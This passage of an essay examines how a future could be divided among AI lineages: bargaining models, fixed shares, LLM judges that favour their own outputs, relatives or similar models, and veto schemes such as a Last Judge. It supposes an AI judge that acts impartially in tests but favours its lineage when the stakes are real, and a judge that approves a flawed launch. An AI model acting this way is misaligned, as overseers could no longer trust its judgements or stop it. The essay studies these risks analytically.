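of its possible value. Adding powerholders helps at first because each one is another chance of getting a bodhisattva. Once there are enough to make at least one bodhisattva or rival likely, adding more makes the result more predictable without improving its average.

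If each of N powerholders independently has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival, the expected value works out as

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. The table takes Forethought's example of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, then adds one destroyer per 100,000, a rate within the range it considers:

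| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Forethought roughly estimates that between one person in a million and one in four is a bodhisattva. It gets this range by multiplying guesses for the share of people committed to doing good (0.1 to 50 percent), the share of those who reflect in the right way (10 to 50 percent) and the share of those who start with the right intuitions (1 to 100 percent). Because the range is so wide, if rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly as much value as the last, up to about 10⁵ or 10⁶ people.

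Other benefits of diversity level off at different points. One comes from people jointly funding something they all value a little. Suppose each lineage values a unit spent on a shared library at 0.3 of a unit spent on its own favourite project. With three lineages, a joint library is worth 0.9 to each for every unit each gives up, so they won't build it. With four it is worth 1.2, so they will. Forethought thinks such deals could keep adding value up to about a million powerholders. Diversity can also improve reflection. A dictator surrounded by flatterers might gain most from having ten to a hundred equals who disagree, while rare insights could justify up to about 10,000 powerholders. The risk that one powerholder destroys a great deal counts against going much beyond 10,000, but Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one actor could do this alone.

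Taking these considerations together, Forethought estimates that the optimal number of powerholders is about 10⁴ to 10⁶. The estimate assumes that the correct moral view is linear in resources and that powerholders differ from each other about as much as two randomly chosen living people, though a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. It leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. Forethought warns that the numbers are very sensitive to its guesses, and thinks the true optimum is probably above this range.

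This is a problem for a hedge with only four lineages. If one in 10,000 sets of values is good and each lineage has one set drawn at random, four lineages have an expected value of about 0.0004. The earlier example avoided the problem by assuming that one of the four was good. Founders who can't assume that need many more lineages, or lineages whose members disagree and control their own resources.

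The model shows how a hedge could succeed without a judge, since nobody has to identify the bodhisattvas. But it relies on an auction whose rules everyone respects and on easygoers who don't change their minds about distant galaxies. Forethought says that a few bodhisattvas no longer add much if more than about one powerholder in ten is a rival.

### Parliaments and bargains

Representatives of the lineages could negotiate instead of using an auction. Philosophers have worked out rules for a similar negotiation, imagined within one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009) offered an early version, the parliamentary model, as a metaphor he did not think was literally correct.

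In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) gave each moral theory delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord suggested that an option with 30 percent of the votes should have a 30 percent chance of winning, so that even a large majority has a reason to offer small minorities a compromise. To avoid choosing something almost nobody supports, they would let the delegates believe that this lottery decides the outcome, but then pick the option with the most votes. They admitted that delegates in a real parliament would see through this. Four lineages of clever AIs presumably would too.

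Newberry and Ord called the parliament a "value-neutral crucible" for compromise, but their own example shows that the outcome can depend on its voting rules. Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 percent confidence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of all vertebrates matters, 10 percent that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20 percent that eating pork is always wrong. If she follows the theory she finds most probable, she should have the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she should have linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They point out that a parliament with other voting rules could reproduce either of the first two methods, which would give her the pork pie or the linguine instead.

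Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the debate with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. Applied to lineages, it selects the division that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

where u is what a lineage gets, d is what it would get if the talks failed, and p is its weight. If each lineage cares only about its own share and would get nothing without a deal, its share equals its weight. At any other division, moving a sliver of the world from a lineage with more than its weight to one with less would raise the product.

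The split depends heavily on what would happen without a deal. Suppose A and B have equal weights, but a war would destroy 40 percent of the world and leave A with 50 percent and B with 10. The formula gives each side what it would have kept anyway plus half of what the deal saves, so A gets 70 percent and B gets 30. A could have gained its larger share just by building a better army. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt noted that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor and that there may be no fact about what would happen if talks failed, so somebody has to choose the no-deal outcome.

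The result also depends on how many choices people negotiate at once. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One of her two moral theories gives most weight to the donation and the other to the killing. If she believes both theories equally and treats the choices separately, under the formula she tosses a coin for each. If she treats them together, each theory can decide the choice to which it gives most weight, so she refuses to kill and gives the money to reducing the risk of extinction. Lineages that bargain over one planet at a time could miss similar trades.

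If value is linear, the formula also rates giving A 40 percent of the world as equal to a lottery in which A has a 40 percent chance of getting everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubted that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a weighted coin. Founders who want a permanent division as insurance are unlikely to accept the lottery either. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred another method, which averages the theories' scores. The published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) leaves open which method is better.

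Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, proposed a parliament of actual AIs. They worried that a powerful AI might abandon values that people wanted it to keep, because it was persuaded that those values were unjustified if evolution had produced them for reasons unconnected with moral truth. They would therefore give power to a group of AIs with different outlooks, and let the group act only when a large majority or all of its members agree.

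They sketched a test but did not report running it. Researchers would train three copies of GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. They would show the copies invented evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing a fictional person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing. Researchers could still adjust the parliament's size, its membership and the level of agreement it needs.

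Dale and Saad assumed that doing nothing for a while is usually safer than doing the wrong thing, and acknowledged that this fails in combat or on a motorway. The assumption is also questionable for dividing the world, because a parliament that needs unanimity would do little more than preserve the original shares, as would the council of judges under the same rule.

### Living with disagreement

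Permanent shares look more attractive if nobody expects the lineages ever to agree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue that much thinking about AI relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different, consistent geometry. They think people can likewise drop convergence and still have a workable, though different, approach to AI safety.

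Leibo and colleagues borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large patchwork quilt. On this view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together even though their members disagree about basic values. People may accept a ruling they dislike because they think the judge is legitimate, because the police will enforce it, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the AI systems they use, and several overlapping authorities to share control, so that no one part of society grows large enough to threaten the rest.

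Their evidence is that disagreements often survive education, information and time to think. That is a good reason not to count on convergence, but it doesn't rule it out, since nobody has yet had the thousands of years of reflection that some philosophers imagine. If the founders permanently divide a world that would have converged, they give up the chance of a score of 1. But if they wait for a convergence that never comes, they will still have to choose a judge, and many people will reject her.

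Leibo and colleagues are also sceptical of neutral rules. They distinguish thick moralities, the detailed codes of particular communities, from thin principles such as fairness or preventing harm, which are supposed to hold everywhere. They argue that anyone who writes thin principles into an AI brings in assumptions from some thick morality. Their own arrangement does this too, because it values peaceful coexistence and opposes concentrated power. A lineage that wants to rule the world for everybody's good could not take part on its own terms. Leibo and colleagues concede that pluralism often depends on widely shared rules of procedure, which they defend as practical and historically contingent.

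### Starting weights

A permanent division needs starting shares, and fairness alone doesn't determine them. Leibo and colleagues point out that cultures differ on whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, or respect for an existing hierarchy. Suppose A, B, C and D have 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the world's people and produce 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent of its output. The founders' probabilities for the four remain 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

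| Basis for the shares | Shares of A, B, C, D (percent) | Expected value if linear | Expected value if square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share per lineage | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Population | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Output | 50, 20, 20, 10 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Founders' probabilities | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

In the last column, all four bases beat the 0.4 from backing A, so the founders can gain from dividing the world without finding the perfect weights, though none of the bases beats 0.4 in the linear column. D's supporters will care much more about the shares themselves, which range from 10 to 40 percent. The last two columns also use the founders' own probabilities, so even the claim that one division is better than another relies on the founders' current view of who is probably good.

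### One lineage or two?

Equal shares also reward lineages for dividing. If one of three lineages splits into two nearly identical ones, the pair holds half the world instead of a third. By splitting into ten, it could hold ten twelfths, or 83 percent, and the others would soon start splitting too.

Moral theories have the opposite problem if a person follows the one she finds most probable. In an example from Newberry and Ord, someone has 90 percent confidence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10 percent in egoism. Egoism wins because each version of utilitarianism has only 9 percent. A parliament avoids this problem because ten groups of 9 delegates have as many votes as one group of 90.

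The Nash formula also avoids it. If two copies of a lineage have weights a and b and want the same thing, their part of the product is xᵃxᵇ, which equals xᵃ⁺ᵇ, so splitting a weight between copies makes no difference. Founders could apply the same principle by making descendants divide their ancestor's share. A lineage with a one-quarter share that split in two would then have two eighths.

This stops the trick, but it makes shares depend permanently on the original list of lineages. Suppose half of D's people reject its values and found a new lineage. They get an eighth of the world, while A keeps its quarter despite having produced no new ideas in a century. If the founders had listed the dissidents separately at the beginning, each of the five lineages would have received a fifth. And if A and B were really two versions of one lineage, listing them separately gave that lineage half the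 world from the start.

The founders could instead give shares to values according to how different they are, but someone would have to measure the differences. Two lineages might disagree about music and religion but treat animals identically. Whether they should count as one lineage or two depends on which of these subjects matter, and people with different values will disagree about that.

### Keeping the shares

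A permanent share also has to last. Suppose value grows with the square root of resources, so that equal shares are worth 0.5 if they hold, and nothing if they collapse. Then they need more than an 80 percent chance of holding to beat the 0.4 from backing A. Over a thousand years, the risk of collapse would have to stay below about 0.022 percent a year.

The lineages could enforce the shares themselves by uniting against any one of them that attacks. But three lineages strong enough to defend the fourth can also take its share, and any two of those three can then take the third's. Leibo and colleagues would rely on many overlapping institutions to prevent this, which might work as long as no single lineage controls them all.

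Whoever enforces the shares also has to decide what counts as an attack. An army crossing a border is an easy case. Harder cases arise when B's factories warm D's climate, when A broadcasts entertainment so absorbing that C's children stop learning their own traditions, or when a religious lineage demands that its neighbours not make images of its prophet. Communities regularly try to extend their rules to outsiders. Leibo and colleagues describe, for example, environmental groups that seek laws binding on everybody and social media companies that apply one set of rules to billions of people. An enforcer who has to allow some of these attempts and stop others will be judging the lineages' values case by case.

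A single enforcer, perhaps an AI system built for the purpose, might be more reliable than an alliance. But an enforcer strong enough to hold four lineages to their shares for a thousand years could also take everything for itself. The founders would therefore need to be at least as sure of its values as they had hoped to be of a judge's.

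## AI systems judging AI systems: how independent the judge is

An AI system might well judge the lineages, because no person could read fifty years of records from four civilizations. But an AI capable enough to do this would probably descend from one of the lineages, or have learned from text they produced. The judgment would then be circular, since a descendant of lineage A, for example, would be deciding whether A should be entrusted with the world.

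Researchers can already study a small version of this problem. AI developers often have one language model grade the answers of others, because this is quicker and cheaper than asking people. They use the grades to rank models and to train new ones, so a judge's preferences can pass into the new models.

### Do language models favour their own work?

An early experiment suggested that models favor their own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. It saw every pair in both orders, which mattered because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice 25 percent of the time and Llama 2's 89 percent of the time. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, the rates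 at which they preferred their own added up to more than 100 percent, so at least one of them was overrating its own summaries.

GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own work better, their preference for it rose roughly in proportion. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the other summary when the researchers swapped the authorship labels. Founders could guard against that by removing the lineages' names from the records, but a judge might still recognize the style.

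A good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and found that much of capable models' self-preference was legitimate. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they favoured their own answers more than weaker models did.

Even a judge that favours its own wrong answer may do so for reasons unrelated to authorship. A model that gets a question wrong is often bad at judging other answers to it too. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how readily a judge chose its own inferior answer over a better one, and how readily it chose another model's inferior answer over the same better one. They counted only the excess of the first over the second as self-preference. When they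 reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, only about a tenth of the self-preference measured by the older methods remained.

The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer (percent) | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 | 59 |
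| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5 | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |

In the rerun of the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models' inferior summaries. But Roytburg and colleagues relied mostly on another AI model, GPT-5, to determine which summaries were inferior, after checking its instructions against a small number of human verdicts.

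Newer models also differ in whether they score their own output above or below that of others. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten of them. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own output 1.09 points higher than that of others and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These raw gaps mix favouritism with differences in quality, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other explanations. An AI from lineage A would therefore not necessarily vote for A, but the results for Gemma and Llama 3.3 give founders good reason to check.

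### Children and grandchildren

An AI that judges model lineages is more likely to evaluate a related model than an exact copy of itself. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether models favour their students, which are models trained on their answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 served as teachers, each answering 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other on 1,305 questions.

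Their score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60 percent of the time when GPT-4o judges, but only 40 percent of the time when Gemini judges. GPT-4o's student wins 50 percent of the time on average, and 60 percent is a fifth higher than that. The same is true of Gemini's student when Gemini judges, so the score is 20 percent. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students would not produce this gap.

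GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6 percent with one kind of student and 27.9 percent with the other. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored about zero and 1.7 percent, so not every pair of teachers showed the effect. Li and colleagues then used the first pair to test more distant relations:

| Who produced the student's training data | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6 |
| A model that had learned from the judge | 19.3 to 22.3 |
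| A different model from the judge's own series | 8.9 |
| A model from a newer series by the judge's developer | 2.8 |

When the student's training data came from a model that had itself learned from the judge, the student was two generations removed from the judge, but the judge's favouritism had hardly weakened. Of these cases, this is the closest to an AI lineage.

When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, although a simple classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time. Founders therefore couldn't rely on a judge to withdraw from evaluating a related system. They would need their own record of which systems had learned from which. They could also have the evidence rewritten in a uniform style. When Li and colleagues did this, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

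The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and assessments of fairness, which is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI to judge values.

### Favouring the family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges favour models from their own family when the judge has written none of the answers. They collected 9,312 judgements on 194 prompts, using four families of open-weight models.

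To measure how much judges favor their own model family, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Comparing how a single judge treats its own family with how it treats the others made the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge hardly biased at all, but only because Qwen models tended to write the best answers and Yi models the worst. In the table, support means the percentage of contests won, with an undecided contest counting as half a win.

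| Family being judged | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a similar method to compare judges of medical answers. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give the same answer, so a model isn't counted as biased just for ranking its own good answer highly.

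Awuni and colleagues also had two people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. The two agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons, and adjusting for their verdicts did not weaken the family effect. Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Each small piece of text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as text from other families, and adjusting for this cut the estimated effect by 61 percent.

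The lean due to ancestry in these experiments would reverse a result only if it was close. If outside judges prefer B to A in 53 percent of comparisons, a judge that leans 7 points towards A will pick A more often, but if they prefer B in 70 percent, the judge will still pick B more often.

Giving each family one seat on a panel reduces the problem. Gemma's judge then adds 2.1 points to its family's support, a quarter of 8.4, and Llama's judge adds about 0.9, so Gemma still gains more than Llama does. Moving away from a balanced panel changed 18.5 percent of the outcomes.

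### Strangers with the same blind spots

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges also favour models that merely make mistakes similar to their own. Founders might prefer a judge unrelated to any of the lineages, but it could still favour some of them for this reason.

The similarity measure subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. In a simple version, if two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually match on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5, because 91 is halfway from 82 to 100. The full measure also depends on which wrong answer each model gives and the probability it assigns to that answer.

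Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the Qwen model's 41. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65.

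They could not prove that similarity caused the higher scores, but there is a simple way it could. If a judge's own answer is wrong, it will reward other models for giving the same answer and penalize those that get the question right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, showed that when a judge's own answers serve as the marking key, it overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates those that are more accurate.

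This could defeat one purpose of a hedge, which is to find a lineage with better values than anybody has today. If C has noticed that some common practice is cruel and the judge's own lineage has not, the judge may count that insight against C.

Choosing a judge from another developer helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed more often in their errors, but so did more accurate models, whoever had made them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models.

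Some relationships between models may also not be publicly known. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A panel that included both would have almost the same judge twice.

AI judges still differ in some of their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that answer length biased three of its four judges but not the fourth. It recommended that people collecting AI judgements consider which biases are acceptable for their purpose. Founders would have to do the same, with far more at stake.

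### Nine judges, two votes

A panel is useful because its members' mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose n judges score a lineage, and each judge's error has variance v, a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Let c be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the panel's average is then

v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n.

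To see why, square the sum of the n errors. On average, this gives n terms of size v, one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of size cv, from pairs of judges. Dividing by n² gives the formula. With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.68v, compared with 0.2v if the judges were independent. Recruiting more of them hardly helps:

| Judges | Variance if c = 0 | Variance if c = 0.2 | Variance if c = 0.6 |
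|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00v | 1.00v | 1.00v |
| 5 | 0.20v | 0.36v | 0.68v |
| 20 | 0.05v | 0.24v | 0.62v |
| 100 | 0.01v | 0.21v | 0.60v |

However many judges the founders appoint, the variance never falls below cv. A panel of n correlated judges is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, five judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than about 1.7.

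The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every judge always overrates A by ten points, the panel's average will be ten points too high, whatever c is.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine models from seven families were correlated. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the most common one among 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent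 of the time. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions.

The problem persists in much newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers. On 400 general comparisons between a better and a worse answer, the judges were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 comparisons from a dataset about the safety of AI answers, average accuracy fell to 71 percent and the correlation was 0.60. In both cases, the three judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On the safety comparisons, their majority vote was right only 68 percent of the time, which is below the judges' average individual accuracy.

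Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent because their errors were largely unrelated to those of the leading models. A panel of six leading models and five small open-weight ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges on the general comparisons and 3.1 on the safety ones. Its majority vote scored 71.3 percent on safety, compared with 68.0 percent for the majority vote of the three leading models, but it scored lower on the general comparisons, at 91.5 percent compared with 93.3. More independence therefore helps only if the added judges are also reasonably good. Founders might gain more from a competent human with different blind spots than from a fourth excellent AI, whatever weights they give their judges.

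### Judging without an answer key

Researchers can count an AI judge's errors only if they know the right answer, or at least agree on one. This is easy enough in mathematics but harder when the standard is what most people chose, as Kohli acknowledged, because the majority answer to a divisive question may be popular without being right. When three AI judges agree with each other about safety but disagree with the people who labelled the data, the judges may share either a mistake or a value that those people lack.

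Nobody has an answer key for judging whole lineages. If one AI judge from each of the four lineages chose C, they could agree because of the evidence or because they all learned from the same human books. Those shared books could also explain agreement between lineages that reflect separately.

The founders could test the judges on cases where people are sure of the answer, as with the thermometer. Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons to measure how much a judge favoured its student models' wrong answers, and reduced that bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points with an adjustment based on a separate set of examples. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. But if favouritism is strongest on subjective questions, a correction based on easy cases will probably be too small for them.

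Founders can test for favouritism without knowing the right answer by having A's descendant and several outsiders rate the same record. If the descendant consistently rates A ten points higher than the outsiders do, ancestry is probably affecting the verdict. That doesn't settle who is right, because the descendant may be partial to A or may understand it better.

The judges in these experiments graded summaries, exam answers and short replies, and had nothing to gain from the result. An AI that wanted its own lineage to inherit the world could do much more than score it a few points too high. It could judge impartially in every test, then favour its lineage when the decision had real consequences.

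## Judges with limited power: vetoes, thresholds and reversible choices

A biased judge does less damage if she controls less. The founders could let a judge block decisions but not make them, require several judges to agree, or let each judge change only a small part of the world at a time. Then they wouldn't need to find someone they can trust with the whole world, and their choice of judge would determine less of the result.

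### How much the judge matters

The admissible judges are the ones a given community would accept. Sensitivity to the judge is how much the result changes as the judge varies over that set while the evidence and the rules stay the same. If sᵢ(j) is the share of the world that lineage i gets under judge j, one way to measure sensitivity is

S = max ½ Σᵢ |sᵢ(j) − sᵢ(k)|,

where the maximum is over all pairs of admissible judges j and k. In other words, find the two judges whose results differ most, and ask what fraction of the world would go to a different lineage if one replaced the other. S is 0 if the judge makes no difference and 1 if she can make all the difference.

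Suppose three admissible judges score four new lineages out of 10:

| Lineage | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| X | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the judge gives everything to her favourite, W wins under Judge 1, X under Judge 2 and Y under Judge 3, so S is 1. Z never wins, although every judge ranks it second.

Suppose the judge may only strike out lineages that she scores below 5, and the survivors divide the world equally. Under each of the three judges, the survivors are Z and that judge's favourite. Z gets half the world in every case, so S falls to 0.5. If scores are proportional to shares, Judge 1 loses little, because she rates an equal mixture of W and Z at 8, compared with 9 for W alone. The lowest rating any of the three judges gives to any possible result rises from 2 to 4.5.

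The cut-off of 5 matters a great deal:

| Judge strikes out scores below | Survivors under Judge 1 | Survivors under Judge 2 | Survivors under Judge 3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | W, X, Y, Z | W, X, Y, Z | W, X, Y, Z | 0 |
| 3 | W, X, Z | X, Y, Z | W, Y, Z | 0.33 |
| 5 | W, Z | X, Z | Y, Z | 0.5 |
| 8 | W | X | Y | 1 |

With a cut-off of 8, striking out lineages amounts to picking the winner. Judge 1 could also get W with a cut-off of 5 by falsely reporting a score of 4 for Z.

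Limiting the number of strikes is safer. If all three judges serve together and each strikes out one lineage, Judge 1 removes Y, Judge 2 removes W and Judge 3 removes X, which leaves Z. This doesn't require the judges' scores to share a common scale. Z still wins if the judges take turns, know one another's rankings and plan ahead, whatever order they go in.

All this depends on having a lineage like Z, which nobody loves but everybody can accept. Low sensitivity is also easy to achieve with useless rules. If the rule is that W always wins, S is 0 because the judge decides nothing, but the founders have then chosen W themselves.

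### A fourth judge

Suppose the founders admit a fourth judge, who scores Z at 0. With a cut-off of 5, Z no longer survives under every admissible judge. If all four judges serve together and each may strike out anything they score below 5, no lineage survives, because the original three remove W, X and Y and the fourth removes Z. Z itself hasn't changed, so its robustness depended on which judges the founders admitted.

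The founders could refuse to admit her, but if their only reason is that she dislikes Z, they are choosing the panel to protect Z. She may also be the only judge who has noticed that Z's comfortable cities depend on the labour of suffering digital minds, whom the other three don't count. The founders would have a better reason to exclude her if she had failed a test unrelated to Z, such as finding the famine hidden in an invented record.

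They could instead let a lineage survive unless more than one judge in four objects to it. Z would then win again, but the founders would have decided in advance how much dissent to ignore.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky described a judge with very little power as a possible safeguard for coherent extrapolated volition, his plan for an AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Before setting the AI irrevocably in motion, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project. The judge could not ask for changes. Yudkowsky thought a refusal would leave humanity no worse off than before.

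He measured influence over the future in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes somebody can choose among. By this measure, the three tries he would allow the programmers come to 1.6 bits. Free choice among four lineages is 2 bits, and a single yes or no is at most 1. The measure doesn't account for the stakes, since one bit may decide whether a wonderful future happens at all. A judge who can refuse more proposals has more influence. If the founders propose W, X, Y and Z one at a time in random order, a judge who holds out for W has a 25 percent chance of getting it with no refusals, 50 percent with one, 75 percent with two, and certainty with three.

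A Last Judge can also mistake an improvement for a disaster. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He thought even a very good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today.

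Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who look at the future their AI would produce and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in combat. But if they refuse to look, a mistake in their design might turn the world into paperclips. One possible compromise is to let a single volunteer look and report only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting her in a room with explosives that go off if she says no, so that she can't tell the programmers what upset her. If they knew, they could keep adjusting the AI until it produced a future they liked.

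Some cases would be hard even for a wise judge. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI gives each infant whatever that infant's extrapolated mind would want. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should become an ordinary adult, so infants might grow into something no longer human. The Last Judge would see the weeping parents, read wise philosophical justifications, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down.

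Whether a Last Judge is worth having depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose that handing the world to a lineage has a 0.4 probability of producing a future worth 1, a 0.5 probability of one worth 0, and a 0.1 probability of one worth −5. Without a Last Judge, going ahead has an expected value of −0.1. If she stops 90 percent of the terrible futures and mistakenly stops 10 percent of the good ones, and stopping is worth 0, the expected value rises to 0.31. Even if she is so easily shocked that she stops 60 percent of the good futures, it is still 0.11. But if the terrible futures were merely worth 0, she could only lower the expected value, from 0.4 to 0.36 if she stopped 10 percent of the good futures and further if she stopped more.

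### When the judge shares the mistake

Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in the bargaining scheme with a randomly chosen dictator, argued in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* that an off switch does not remove the urgent need to work out what the AI should aim at. In the proposal he discussed, the designers would give the switch to an idealized version of somebody, rather than to a living human as in Yudkowsky's.

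Several of his objections apply to either kind of judge. The switch may fail, which is especially bad if the designers went ahead only because they trusted it. Reckless people may remove it because they are sure their aim is right. Sensible people may disable it after it stops several launches, if they suspect a malfunction and fear a rival is about to launch something worse.

His longer argument is about a switch that works. The designers want an idealized version of a man called Steve to check their AI, but they have misunderstood what a human mind is, so they idealize something that isn't quite Steve. The resulting mind is clever enough to see the mistake and know that it did not come from a human. It feels uncomfortable about overruling humans, so it approves the launch. Steve never noticed the misunderstanding, so he doesn't object, and neither does the AI, because the mistaken definitions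 determine its goal.

Requiring the idealized judge to approve of the procedure that produced her is a natural precaution, but Cederborg pointed out that it can backfire. Suppose the same hidden mistake affects both that procedure and the AI's aim. A judge who understood the mistake might reject both, and the requirement would then exclude her in favour of one who didn't understand it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a plan has a 20 percent chance of containing a disastrous flaw. If the judge misses one flaw in ten, regardless of what the designers missed, the chance of disaster falls to 2 percent. But if half the possible flaws come from assumptions the judge shares with the designers, and the judge misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, the chance falls only to 11 percent.

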